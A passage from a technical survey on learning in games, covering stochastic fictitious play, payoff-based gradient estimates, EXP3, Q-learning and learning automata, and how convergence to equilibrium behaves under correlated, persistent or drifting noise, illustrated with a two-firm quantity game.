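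This rules out cycles, because a closed orbit would enclose a region that the dynamics carry onto itself, so the region's area could not shrink. A theorem of Hirsch and Pugh then implies that the limit set contains only rest points. If there are at most countably many rest points, beliefs converge almost surely to one of them. This condition always holds for logit choice because its formula is analytic. When the two players' shocks are independent, the frequency of each combination of actions also converges to the product of the separate frequencies, which answers the objection about correlated play.

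If several equilibria exist, the one that beliefs converge to depends on chance. Benaïm and Hirsch show that if the shocks give every combination of actions a positive probability, beliefs have a positive probability of converging to any given asymptotically stable equilibrium, including an inefficient one. In sufficiently smooth games, the probability of converging to a linearly unstable equilibrium is zero. Even when play converges to an excellent equilibrium, the players still choose every combination of actions infinitely often, because the shocks never stop.

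### Games with more actions or more players

The area argument works only in two dimensions. In three or more dimensions, volume also shrinks, but a cycle encloses no volume, so this does not rule out cycles. Benaïm and Hirsch found persistent cycling in Jordan's three-player matching game. Proving convergence in larger games therefore requires additional assumptions about the game's structure.

Hofbauer and Sandholm found the structure they needed in a result about individual choice. Take a player who adds a random shock to the payoff of each action and picks the best. If the shocks have a positive density and produce smooth choice probabilities, this player behaves exactly like one who chooses a probability vector y to maximise

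⟨y, π⟩ − V(y),

where π lists the expected payoffs and V is a fixed convex penalty. For logit choice, V(y) = ηΣy_j ln y_j, which is lowest when the probabilities are equal. This has the same form as the mirror map Q. The difference between the two learning rules is that exponential weights apply the map to an ever-growing total of payoffs, so that even a slight lasting advantage eventually leads to near-certain choice of one action. Stochastic fictitious play with two players applies it to average payoffs, and its choices stay random.

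The penalty makes it possible to find a function that is monotone along all solutions. In a two-player zero-sum game, let G(z) be the total the players could gain, penalties included, by switching from z to their smoothed best responses. G is zero only at a rest point. Along the mean dynamics, dG/dt ≤ −G, because V is convex and the terms involving both players' payoffs cancel. All solutions therefore approach the same rest point, and beliefs converge to it almost surely, however many actions each player has.

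In a potential game with any number of players, the common payoff minus the sum of the players' penalties rises along solutions of the differential equation. If the distribution of the shocks is smooth enough to rule out the problem with long lines of rest points, beliefs converge almost surely to a connected set of rest points. Under a further condition that typical games satisfy, they converge to a single stable rest point.

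A similar argument applies to symmetric two-player games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. This is a mixed strategy that uses every action and, against any similar strategy, does better than that strategy does against itself. The two players in each round come from a larger group, and everyone's beliefs are the frequencies of all past actions in the group. Beliefs again converge almost surely to a unique rest point.

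Supermodular games require a different proof. In these games, a player gains more from raising their action when the others choose higher actions, as when one firm's investment makes investing more profitable for other firms. If one solution of the differential equation starts with higher frequencies of high actions than another, its frequencies remain higher. A theorem about such order-preserving systems implies that solutions from almost all starting points converge to rest points.

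But the exceptions matter, because noisy play might follow one of them. Hofbauer and Sandholm give an example with five or more players in a ring, each of whom wants to match the next. Two stable equilibria attract almost every solution, but solutions on the surface between the two basins of attraction can approach a periodic orbit. For supermodular games in general, they prove only that beliefs converge to rest points or to such an unstable surface. Beliefs are certain to converge to a rest point if there is only one, or if the dynamics is smooth and has at most two dimensions. Benaïm had conjectured that noise always drives play off these surfaces, and had proved it under additional assumptions.

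### Best responses without shocks

Without shocks, a player's best response jumps when beliefs cross a point of indifference, and at that point it is a whole set of actions. An ordinary differential equation cannot describe this motion. Benaïm and colleagues use a differential inclusion,

dz/dt ∈ F(z),

where F(z) is a set of permitted velocities. For fictitious play, F(z) contains every best response to z, and every mixture of best responses, minus z. Several solutions may leave the same point. The limit theorem survives if the sets F(z) are non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, if they grow at most linearly with z, and if limits of permitted velocities are also permitted. Bounded play still converges to an internally chain transitive set, whose definition now allows any solution of the inclusion between jumps.

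They apply this to games in which all players receive a common payoff U that is concave in each player's action. Along a solution,

dU/dt ≥ Σ_i (the most that player i could gain by deviating alone),

so U rises until nobody can gain. If the values of U at the Nash equilibria contain no interval, the limit points of fictitious play form a connected set of Nash equilibria on which U is constant. These are equilibria of the original game, but the convergence concerns past frequencies, and the players' choices may still jump back and forth.

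A coordination game with two players and two actions shows why the theorem needs chain transitivity. The game has two pure equilibria and a mixed one between them. The smallest set that attracts all solutions contains these three equilibria and the two line segments that connect them, so attraction alone would allow play to converge to any point on the segments. Solutions along each segment move only away from the mixed equilibrium, so the three equilibria are the only internally chain transitive sets, and fictitious play always converges to one of them.

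## Players who observe only their own payoff

Stochastic fictitious play requires players to see what their opponents did. A firm that sees only its own profit can still learn whether to raise or lower its output by varying it at random and checking whether profit tends to be higher when output is higher.

### Estimating a slope from one payoff

Suppose player i's action is a single number, and let x_i be the player's current base point. The player draws W_i = +1 or −1 with equal probability, plays x_i + δW_i and receives a payoff U. The estimate of the payoff gradient is

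v̂_i = U × W_i/δ.

A single estimate of this kind is usually far off, but its expected value is nearly right. The payoff enters with a plus sign after an upward move and a minus sign after a downward one, so

E[v̂_i] = (u_i(x_i + δ) − u_i(x_i − δ))/(2δ),

where u_i is the expected payoff, averaged over the opponents' own perturbations. This is the slope of the line joining two points on the player's payoff curve. The opponents' perturbations and the demand shock do not distort it, because they are independent of W_i.

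The slope is an average of v_i over profiles in which each player is within δ of their base point. With N players and Lipschitz constant L, v_i at these profiles differs from its value at the base point by at most L√N δ, so the bias is at most of order δ. Because W_i² = 1, the mean square of the estimate, which bounds its variance, is E[U²]/δ². A smaller δ therefore reduces the bias but increases the variance.

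Take the two firms with base points 2 and 3, δ = ½ and no demand shock. The true value of v_1 is 9 − 4 − 3 = 2. Firm 1's estimate depends on the two random signs:

| Firm 1 plays | Firm 2 plays | Firm 1's profit | Firm 1's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 | −12 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −15 |

The four estimates average exactly 2, since the bias is zero when v is linear. But no single estimate is close to 2, and their standard deviation is 15.6. Demand shocks with variance 4 raise the standard deviation to 17.7, whereas a firm that can see the price has an error with a standard deviation of 2.

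Comparing the profits from 2.5 and 1.5 can mislead firm 1 because the other players may move between the two trials, as *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) points out. If firm 2 moves from 2.5 to 3.5 between trials, firm 1's profits are 10 and 6, and it infers a slope of 4. The paper therefore uses the one-payoff estimate, which it takes from Spall and from Flaxman and colleagues. When an action has d components, W is a random vector of length 1 and the estimate has an extra factor of d.

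A firm at its capacity limit cannot perturb its output upwards, so Bravo and colleagues shift the base point slightly inwards before perturbing it. With quantities between 0 and 2 and δ = 0.1, a firm with a base point of 2 shifts it to 1.9 and then plays 1.8 or 2. The shift adds a second bias, also of order δ.

### Convergence in strictly monotone games

The players now use these estimates in gradient play, with a perturbation size δ_n that shrinks along with the step size γ_n. The distance-based proof for strictly monotone games needs two changes. The bias can raise the squared distance to equilibrium by an amount of order γ_nδ_n per round, and the noise adds an amount of order γ_n²/δ_n². The Robbins–Siegmund lemma still applies if both have finite sums. Bravo and colleagues prove that the actions actually played converge almost surely to the Nash equilibrium when γ_n and δ_n tend to zero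 and

Σγ_n = ∞, Σγ_nδ_n is finite, and Σγ_n²/δ_n² is finite.

With γ_n = n^−a and δ_n = n^−b, where a is at most 1, the last two conditions become

1 − a < b < a − ½.

Such a b exists only if a is above ¾, so the steps must shrink faster than under gradient feedback, where any a above ½ is enough. Taking a = 1 and b = ⅓ works, since ⅓ lies between 0 and ½. Both series then have terms of order n^−4/3.

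In their model, the players see the exact payoff of the profile they play. Independent demand shocks with bounded variance would not affect the theorem, because they leave the mean of the estimate unchanged and add variance of order 1/δ_n², the same order it already has. The theorem also covers some games that are not strictly monotone, because it allows a fixed positive weight on each player's term in the inner product. One of their examples that needs such weights is an auction in which bidders value a resource differently and receive shares in proportion to their bids.

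For strongly monotone games, they show that with steps proportional to 1/n and perturbations proportional to n^−1/3, the mean squared distance to equilibrium is at most of order n^−1/3. The constant in the step size must exceed 1/(6μ), which is ⅙ for the two firms. Making the bound ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many with gradient feedback.

The rate can be improved without changing the estimate. The exponent ⅓ comes from counting the bias at γ_nδ_n per round, as though play were always far from equilibrium. In fact, the bias affects the squared distance D_n by an amount proportional to γ_nδ_n√D_n, which becomes smaller as play approaches equilibrium. Part of the pull towards equilibrium can absorb this term, and for some constants B and C

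E[D_{n+1}] ≤ (1 − μγ_n)E[D_n] + Bγ_nδ_n² + Cγ_n²/δ_n².

With steps of order 1/n and a large enough constant, the mean squared distance is then of order δ_n² + 1/(nδ_n²). The two terms balance at δ_n = n^(−1/4), which gives a rate of n^(−1/2). Huang and Hu (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Learning in Continuous Games via Residual Pseudogradient Estimates*, credit this rate to later work by Tatarenko and Kamgarpour and by Lin and colleagues. Shamir showed in 2013 that this is the best possible rate for a single player who observes a smooth, strongly concave payoff with noise.

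### Reusing the previous payoff

Most of the noise in the one-payoff estimate comes from the general level of the payoff, which says nothing about the slope. If both firms received a fixed subsidy of 100, their incentives would stay the same but their estimates would become far noisier. The residual estimate removes most of this noise by subtracting the previous round's payoff:

v̂_i = (U_n − U_{n−1}) × W_i/δ.

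The previous payoff is independent of the new W_i, so subtracting it doesn't change the estimate's mean. In the example with base points 2 and 3, suppose firm 1's previous profit was 7.5. Its four possible estimates are now 0, 5, 3 and 0. They still average 2, but the standard deviation drops from 15.6 to 2.1. The difference between successive payoffs shrinks roughly in proportion to δ, so the variance stays bounded as δ tends to zero.

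Huang and Hu combine this estimate with two variants of the extragradient method that need only one round per update. In strongly monotone games, the mean squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. They also prove almost-sure convergence for a broader class, the pseudo-monotone plus games. A game is pseudo-monotone if ⟨v(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0 implies ⟨v(x), x − y⟩ ≤ 0. The "plus" condition also requires v(x) = v(y) when the first inequality holds and the second inner product is zero. The theorem covers co-coercive games, which satisfy both conditions and can have many equilibria, but not the bilinear game, which satisfies only the first.

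Huang and Hu's rate, close to 1/n, is faster than Shamir's limit for noisy payoffs because their players observe the exact value of their objective. In an expected-payoff game, each profit contains a new demand shock that the subtraction cannot remove. If firm 1 made its previous profit of 7.5 by selling 2.5 units, shocks with variance 4 raise the standard deviation of the residual estimate from 2.1 to 13.1. This is still below 17.7, but the variance again grows like 1/δ² as δ shrinks. With persistent payoff noise, the residual estimate can therefore reduce the constant in the error but does not achieve the faster rate.

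### Merely monotone games

One-payoff estimates do not stop the circling in the bilinear game, because on average they only reproduce the payoff gradient. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2016), in *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games*, stated that their method converges in all pseudo-monotone games, which would include this one. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games*, noted that such a rule does not converge under monotonicity alone and added a vanishing pull towards the origin (Tikhonov regularisation).

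Their players draw W from a standard normal distribution instead of choosing between +1 and −1. The estimate is still the payoff times W/δ, with a bias of order δ and a variance of order 1/δ². The base points converge almost surely to a Nash equilibrium, but convergence is extremely slow with the parameters in their example. The pull has weight n^−1/27, so after a million rounds it still has 60% of its initial strength. A normal perturbation can also be arbitrarily large, so the players sometimes have to try actions outside their feasible sets.

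*Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2020) solves the second problem. A player whose draw falls outside the feasible set plays the nearest feasible action but still uses the original draw in the estimate. To limit the resulting error, the method keeps the base points a small distance from the boundary. This distance shrinks more slowly than δ_n, so infeasible draws become increasingly rare. The base points converge almost surely to the least-norm equilibrium. By the paper's theorem, the actions played converge to it in probability. They also converge almost surely if δ_n shrinks like a power of n, as in the paper's examples, because very large normal draws are rare enough.

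The pull must fade even more slowly than with gradient feedback. If its weight is ε_n = n^−e, a + e must again be below 1. Payoff-based estimates also require a above ¾, so e must be below ¼. One of their examples uses a = 0.76, b = 0.25 and e = 0.23, for games whose least-norm equilibrium lies in the interior. With these values, the regularised equilibrium in the contribution game with actions between 0 and 5 is about 2.94 for each player after a million rounds, compared with 3 in the limit.

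### Finite games and importance weighting

In a finite game, the payoff gradient lists the expected payoff of each available action, but the player observes only the payoff of the action it chose. Importance weighting estimates the full list by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action and entering zero for all the others. If an action has probability p and payoff U, its entry is U/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so the entry's mean equals the action's expected payoff. For example, a player who chooses tails with probability 0.2 and earns 1 records 5 for tails and 0 for heads.

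The estimate is unbiased but very noisy for rarely chosen actions. If tails always earns 1 and is chosen with probability p, the variance of its entry is 1/p − 1, which is 4 when p = 0.2 and 99 when p = 0.01. The player can limit the variance by choosing an action uniformly at random in a fraction of rounds. The largest possible variance is then inversely proportional to that fraction, so it grows more slowly as the fraction shrinks than the 1/δ² variance for continuous actions does as δ shrinks.

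EXP3, which Auer and colleagues introduced in 2002, applies exponential weights to these estimates. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of about t^−1/2, but their current strategies generally do not converge, just as gradient play circles in matching pennies. If exploration fades slowly enough to limit the noise, play that starts near a strict equilibrium can converge to it with high probability.

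### The last iterate in zero-sum games

Researchers have since designed payoff-based rules whose current strategies do converge in zero-sum games. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) measure the error by the exploitability gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. They prove that if neither player observes the other's actions, no rule can make the root mean square of this gap shrink faster than t^−1/4 in every game. The rate is limited because a player near equilibrium gives the opponent little to learn from.

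The proof uses two similar games in which player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to play each of two actions with probability 1/2. Player 1's equilibrium strategy differs between the games. If player 2's probabilities differ from 1/2 by d_t in round t, the mean payoff of player 1's first action differs between the games by 4d_t s, where s measures how different the games are. When d_t = 0, player 1's payoffs contain no information about which game is being played.

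If two games differ by s, player 1 can tell them apart by round T only if s²Σd_t² reaches some constant, where d_t is player 2's distance from equilibrium in round t. If d_t shrinks like t^−r, the sum Σd_t² grows like T^(1−2r), so player 1 cannot detect differences smaller than about T^−(½−r), and its own error is of that order. Both players can therefore converge at the rate T^−r only if r ≤ ½ − r, which means r ≤ ¼.

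Fiegel and colleagues reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors, by separating exploration from equilibrium play. In a shrinking fraction of rounds, both players run a version of EXP3, and in all other rounds they play the average strategies it has produced so far. They share a random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds. If they explore in a fraction t^−1/3 of rounds, the mean gap is of order t^−1/3, but the gap's root mean square is of order t^−1/6 because the gap is large in the exploration rounds. Exploring in a fraction t^−1/2 of rounds reduces the root mean square to order t^−1/4.

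This convergence is in mean, not almost sure, because the exploration rounds become rarer but never stop, and the strategies played in them need not approach equilibrium. A second method of theirs avoids separate exploration rounds by adding a strong regulariser to EXP3, but the players must choose its strength based on how many rounds they will play.

A player who also observes the opponent's actions avoids the obstacle, because they can estimate every entry of the payoff table directly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case that converges at a rate of t^−1/2 with high probability.

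*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies bilinear zero-sum games in which the players choose from arbitrary closed, bounded and convex sets. It proves that, for any p the players choose in advance, with probability at least 1 − p the gap is of order k^−1/4 in every round k, up to logarithmic factors. The only earlier guarantee for such games under the same feedback, by Dong and colleagues, was a rate of k^−1/6 that held only for the expected strategies.

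The algorithm works in phases, and phase t lasts about t³ rounds times a logarithmic factor. With p = 0.05, phase 10 has about 9,700 rounds. In about half the rounds of a phase, a player uses its base strategy, and in the others it moves a fraction 1/t² of the way towards a randomly chosen exploratory strategy. The player estimates the slope by dividing the difference between the payoffs in the two kinds of rounds by that fraction. It feeds the estimates into a learning rule that counts the latest gradient twice, as a forecast of the next one. The average of the rule's outputs becomes the base strategy of the next phase.

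After t phases, this average is within about 1/t of equilibrium. Since t phases take about t⁴ rounds, the error in round k is about k^(−1/4). The players explore only near the base strategy, so the guarantee applies to every round.

The theorem requires players to observe the exact expected payoff of the strategies they choose. The opponent's small moves cause only small payoff changes, which remain bounded after division by 1/t². A payoff shock with variance σ² would add about σ²t⁴ to the variance of each slope estimate. Averaging over t³ rounds would leave about σ²t, which grows from phase to phase. The theorem therefore does not cover noisy payoffs, including when players see only the payoff of an action sampled from their mixed strategy. Fiegel and colleagues treat that case. Maiti and colleagues leave open the best possible rate under exact payoffs and whether their result extends to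 monotone games.

### Individual Q-learning

Instead of accumulating payoffs, a player can keep a running estimate Q(a) of what each action a earns. In the individual Q-learning of Leslie and Collins (2005), the player uses these estimates as the expected payoffs in logit choice, which gives each action a probability π(a). After playing a and receiving U, the player updates only that action's estimate:

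Q(a) becomes Q(a) + γ_n(U − Q(a))/π(a).

Dividing by π(a) compensates for how rarely the player tries some actions, so all estimates adjust at the same average speed. In matching pennies with η = ½, suppose player 1's estimates are 0.4 for heads and 0 for tails. The player then chooses heads with probability 0.69. If the player chooses tails, wins 1 and uses a step of 0.1, the estimate for tails rises by 0.1/0.31 to 0.32, and the probability of heads falls to 0.54.

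The mean dynamics move each Q(a) towards the action's current expected payoff. In a two-player game, expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. So if Q starts as the payoffs against some frequencies z, and z follows the stochastic fictitious play dynamics dz/dt = B(z) − z, then Q stays equal to the payoffs against z. The rest points are therefore Nash distributions, the equilibria of the perturbed game. A player can thus learn the same behaviour as in stochastic fictitious play without seeing what the opponent does.

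With three or more players this link breaks down, because payoffs depend on products of the opponents' probabilities. According to Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, researchers have shown convergence of individual Q-learning only for two-player zero-sum games and for two-player partnership games with countably many equilibria. (In a partnership game, both players receive the same payoff.)

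### Learning automata

A learning automaton skips the payoff estimates and adjusts its choice probabilities directly. In the linear reward–inaction scheme, a player who chooses an action and receives a payoff U between 0 and 1 moves its probabilities a fraction γU of the way towards certain choice of that action. With γ = 0.1 and U = 0.5, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.62. Every positive payoff reinforces the chosen action, even if another action would have earned more. Better actions still gain on average, because the expected change in an action's probability is

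γ × (its probability) × (its expected payoff − the player's average payoff).

These are the replicator dynamics, which also describe exponential weights. The automaton needs no importance weighting because a rarely chosen action simply changes slowly.

Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar studied such automata in 1994, in games with random payoffs and players who know nothing about each other. They proved that every stable stationary point of the algorithm is a Nash equilibrium, and that play converges to a desirable solution when all players receive the same payoff. These results apply in the limit of very small steps. Chasparis points out that with a constant step, play can settle on a profile that is not an equilibrium. For example, if an inferior action has reached probability 0.9 and always earns 0.5, then with γ = 0.1 there is about a 13% chance that the player never picks another action.

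Occasional random choices prevent such a permanent lock-in. In the companion paper *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, November 2025), each player chooses an action uniformly at random with a small probability. Each player also keeps an aspiration level, a slow-moving average of its past payoffs. A payoff above this level reinforces the chosen action in full, while a payoff below it reinforces the action less.

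In the stag hunt, for example, two players earn 5 each if both hunt stag and 4 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter 3. Suppose both have been hunting hare, so their aspiration levels are 4, and one tries stag and earns 1. A plain automaton would reinforce stag with weight 1. Chasparis's rule lowers that weight by a constant times the shortfall from the aspiration level, here 3, down to a small positive minimum. If the constant is 0.3, the weight is 0.1, so the player is less likely to drift away from the equilibrium after one experiment.

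Chasparis's theorem covers weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs. In these games, players can reach a pure Nash equilibrium from any profile through a finite series of changes, each made by one player and raising that player's payoff. All finite potential games are weakly acyclic, but matching pennies is not, since it has no pure equilibrium. The observed payoffs may contain bounded noise. Earlier aspiration-based rules handled noise only by having all players hold their actions fixed during shared exploration phases.

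Play converges in the sense of stochastic stability, which is weaker than almost-sure convergence. The step size stays constant and the players never stop experimenting, so they repeatedly leave every equilibrium. Chasparis therefore studies the fraction of time that play spends near each profile in the long run. For small enough steps and noise, the profiles that keep a positive share of that time as experiments become ever rarer are the pure Nash equilibria. Which of them dominates depends on the game and the parameters. In the stag hunt, earlier perturbed automata could favour hunting hare, the safer choice, although both players would prefer the stag equilibrium.

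### Exact and perturbed equilibria

Whether play reaches an exact equilibrium depends largely on whether exploration fades. If the two firms keep δ at ½ forever and only shrink their steps, their base points still converge to 3 units each, because their estimates are unbiased. But their actual quantities keep jumping between 2.5 and 3.5, which lowers each firm's expected profit from 9 to 9 − δ² = 8.75. In games with nonlinear payoff gradients, the base points would generally settle slightly away from the equilibrium.

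| Rule | Games | What play reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One-payoff gradient estimates with shrinking δ | strictly monotone | the exact equilibrium, almost surely |
| The same with a fading pull | merely monotone | the exact least-norm equilibrium; base points almost surely |
| Residual estimates | pseudo-monotone plus, exact payoffs | an exact critical point, almost surely |
| EXP3 with fading exploration rounds | two-player zero-sum, finite | the exact equilibria, in mean |
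| Phased averaging | bilinear zero-sum, exact payoffs | the exact equilibria, with any chosen probability below 1 |
| Individual Q-learning with fixed η | two-player zero-sum or partnership | a perturbed equilibrium |
| Reward–inaction automata | common payoffs | a pure equilibrium in the small-step limit; other profiles possible with constant steps |
| Aspiration-based automata | weakly acyclic, positive payoffs | exact pure equilibria for most of the time, as experiments become rare |

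## What the i.i.d. assumption does and what happens without it

In an i.i.d. environment, each round's state ξ is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This produces the kind of noise that most convergence theorems assume, though few of the proofs use every part of the i.i.d. assumption. Real markets often violate it because good weeks tend to follow good weeks and customers react to what firms do. Whether play still converges, and to what, depends on which part of the assumption fails.

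### What independent draws supply

A player's expected payoff is the same function in every round only if the distribution of states stays the same. With a fixed distribution, the game's equilibria also stay the same, so play can converge to one.

The gradient estimates are unbiased because each week's shock is independent of the past. The firms choose this week's quantities based on earlier weeks, so the quantities are independent of this week's shock. The expected error given the past is therefore zero, which makes the error martingale-difference noise. If the firms could see the shock before choosing, they would produce more in good weeks, and the average of their observations would not be the payoff gradient at any one profile.

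Independence puts no limit on the size of the noise. That takes a separate moment condition, usually finite variance.

Most proofs need only the unbiasedness and moment conditions. For instance, Chandak and colleagues' theorem on co-coercive games assumes martingale-difference noise with a variance bound, not independent draws. This allows a kind of dependence common in markets. Suppose demand shocks are ±1 in calm months and ±4 in volatile ones, with both signs always equally likely. The size of next week's shock is then fairly predictable, but its sign is not. The conditional mean is still zero, the variance never exceeds 16, and the firms' quantities converge to 3 just as they do with i.i.d. shocks.

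The players' errors may also be correlated with each other, as the two firms' errors are because both see the same price. Here the correlation helps, because a common shock affects only total output, where the pull towards equilibrium is strongest. With steps of 1/n, the mean squared distance to equilibrium is about 0.4σ²/n in the long run. If each firm had an independent shock of variance σ², half of the noise would affect the difference between their outputs, and the mean squared distance would be about 1.2σ²/n.

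The players' own experiments, by contrast, must be independent. Suppose the firms see only their profits and use the one-payoff estimates of the previous section, but always raise or lower their quantities together. Firm 1 then measures how its profit changes when both firms expand. At equal quantities x this slope is 9 − 4x instead of 9 − 3x, so the firms settle at 2.25 units each. This quantity maximises their joint profit, so synchronised experiments would produce the cartel outcome without any agreement.

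### Four kinds of demand

In each of the following environments, the price is 10 + ξ − x_1 − x_2, and both firms follow gradient play with shrinking steps, using price − 1 − x_i as the gradient estimate.

| Demand shock ξ | Limit of each firm's quantity | Nash quantity |
|---|---|---|
| fresh each week, mean zero | 3 | 3 |
| correlated from week to week, long-run mean zero | 3 | 3, if firms cannot adjust to last week's demand |
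| one draw that lasts for ever | 3 + ξ/3 | 3 + ξ/3 in the game the firms actually face |
| fresh each week, with mean 0.2(x_1 + x_2) | 9/2.6 ≈ 3.46 | 3.75 |

With fresh shocks, the limit follows from the theorem on strictly monotone games. With one lasting shock, the firms face the same demand curve every week, so their gradient estimates contain no noise and they converge to the equilibrium for that curve, where 9 + ξ − 3x = 0. If ξ = 1.5, each firm ends up at 3.5 units. The average over many separate markets, each with its own draw, would still be close to 3, but a single pair of firms cannot learn the average game because it only ever faces one demand curve. If demand has a lasting component a as well as fresh weekly shocks, the limit is 3 + a/3.

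### Shocks that persist

Suppose demand is either good (ξ = 2) or bad (ξ = −2), and each week's state carries over to the next with probability 0.9. Good and bad weeks are equally common in the long run, so the shocks average to zero. But after a good week the expected shock is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, so the shocks are not martingale-difference noise. The distance-based proof then fails because the term ⟨w_n, x_n − x*⟩ no longer has mean zero. After a run of good weeks, the firms tend to produce more than 3 units, and the next shock will probably push their output further upward.

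The quantities converge anyway, because the pushes cancel over longer periods. As before, the difference between the firms shrinks to zero whatever the shocks, and the error in total output, s_n = x_1 + x_2 − 6, follows

s_{n+1} = (1 − 3γ_n)s_n + 2γ_nξ_n.

If the series Σγ_nξ_n converges, the combined effect of all remaining shocks, R_n = 2Σ_{k≥n} γ_kξ_k, tends to zero. Let z_n = s_n + R_n. Substituting gives

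z_{n+1} = (1 − 3γ_n)z_n + 3γ_nR_n,

so in each round z_n moves a fraction 3γ_n of the way towards R_n. Since the steps have an infinite sum and R_n tends to zero, z_n tends to zero as well, and so does s_n.

To show that the series converges, one can split each shock into an unpredictable part and a part that cancels:

ξ_n = 5(ξ_n − 0.8ξ_{n−1}) + 4(ξ_{n−1} − ξ_n).

The first bracket is the surprise in this week's shock. It has mean zero given the past, so the sum of the surprises multiplied by their step sizes converges if Σγ_n² is finite. The second bracket is a difference between successive shocks. When we multiply these differences by the steps and add them up, almost everything cancels except terms of the form (γ_n − γ_{n+1})ξ_n, whose coefficients add up to at most γ_1 for decreasing steps. The quantities therefore converge to 3 almost surely if the steps decrease and satisfy the two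 Robbins–Monro conditions.

The general version of this trick is to solve the Poisson equation, which means finding a function h of the state such that h(ξ) minus the expected value of h at the next state equals the error in state ξ. In the example, h(ξ) = 5ξ. A solution exists if the influence of the starting state fades fast enough. When the error also depends on the players' actions, h does too. If h changes smoothly with the actions, the changes in the actions from step to step add only terms of order γ_n², which have a finite sum.

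Persistence slows convergence. The surprises, when multiplied by 5, have a variance of 36, whereas the shocks have a variance of 4. With steps of 1/n, the firms therefore need about nine times as many weeks to reach the same accuracy.

*Methods for Solving Variational Inequalities with Markovian Stochasticity* (Solodkin, Ermoshin and colleagues, 2024) measures persistence by the mixing time τ. For any two starting states, the probabilities of any event t rounds later differ by at most 2^(−t/τ). In the example the difference is 0.8^t, so the mixing time is about 3.1 weeks.

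The current shock is correlated with current play but almost independent of play several mixing times earlier. Instead of solving the Poisson equation, the proof replaces current play with that earlier play and bounds how far play can have moved since. The result covers the extragradient method with a small constant step γ, in games that are strongly monotone and Lipschitz in every state of the environment. Up to a logarithmic factor, the mean squared distance to equilibrium falls geometrically to a remaining error of order γτ²σ²/μ, where σ bounds the noise at the equilibrium.

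The factor τ² is probably too pessimistic. Solodkin and colleagues ran their method on a zero-sum game with two-state noise much like the good and bad weeks above, and the spread of play grew roughly in proportion to τ. The two-firm example is consistent with this. If the correlation between successive shocks is r, persistence multiplies the effective variance by (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is about 2.9τ for highly persistent shocks. Beznosikov and colleagues had earlier obtained a linear dependence on τ, but their method averages roughly τ draws per update.

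Play converges to 3, but a firm could do better by adjusting its quantity to whether the previous week was good or bad. After a good week, if its rival makes 3 units, its best quantity is (9 + 1.6 − 3)/2 = 3.8. So (3, 3) is an equilibrium only if the firms must choose the same quantity after good and bad weeks.

The problem becomes harder when players influence the state, as when a firm's unsold stock depends on what it produced last week. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, Etesami (2026) lets each player control its own Markov chain, while payoffs depend on everyone's states and actions. A player sees only its own state and payoff and does not know how its actions affect its next state. As the players' policies change, so does the long-run distribution of the states, and the actual states lag behind it. Etesami handles this by comparing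 actual play with a hypothetical run in which players keep their policies from a slightly earlier round. If the game is variationally stable everywhere, so that the payoff gradient always points partly towards the equilibrium, the policies converge to an approximate equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired.

### Demand that drifts

Fresh shocks each week also change the firms' game slightly, but they count as noise because they average out around a fixed game. A market that grows or shrinks has no such average.

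Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games*, let the payoff gradient v_n change from round to round. Suppose first that the games settle down to a strictly monotone game with payoff gradient v, and let R_n be the largest difference between v_n(x) and v(x) over all profiles. The drift acts like a bias in the gradient estimates. If the estimates are otherwise unbiased, play converges almost surely to the equilibrium of the limiting game when

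Σγ_n = ∞, Σγ_nR_n is finite, and Σγ_n²M_n² is finite,

where M_n² bounds the mean square of the gradient estimate. The players' step sizes must also approach a fixed ratio to each other. With steps of n^−p and a drift of order n^−r, the second condition becomes p > 1 − r, so the more slowly the games settle, the faster the steps have to shrink.

In the two-firm game this condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the mean shock in week n is 1/ln n, which fades so slowly that Σγ_nR_n diverges for every step size n^−p with p ≤ 1. Apart from noise, the error in total output still moves a fraction 3γ_n of the way towards two thirds of the mean shock each week. This target tends to zero, so the error does too. The argument relies on a correction towards equilibrium that grows in proportion to the distance from it. Strict monotonicity does not guarantee such a correction, so the general proof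 needs the total effect of the drift to be finite.

If the games never settle, play has no fixed profile to converge to, but it may still be able to follow the moving equilibrium. Duvocelle and colleagues show that in strongly monotone games the average distance between play and the current equilibrium can tend to zero, and they bound this distance in terms of how much the games vary. The equilibrium must not move too much in total, since no rule can follow one that keeps jumping unpredictably. Their proof divides play into batches of rounds and compares the players' results in each batch with those of a fixed profile, because the mean dynamics keep changing and no single differential equation describes them.

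Small steps make firms slow to adjust when the market changes. Suppose both firms have settled at 3 units when, in week 1,000, mean demand rises permanently by 3, which moves the equilibrium to 4 units each. The firms need about 1,150 weeks to cover 90% of the distance with steps of 1/n, but only seven weeks with a constant step of 0.1. With a constant step, however, weekly noise keeps moving the quantities around the equilibrium.

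### Demand that responds to the firms

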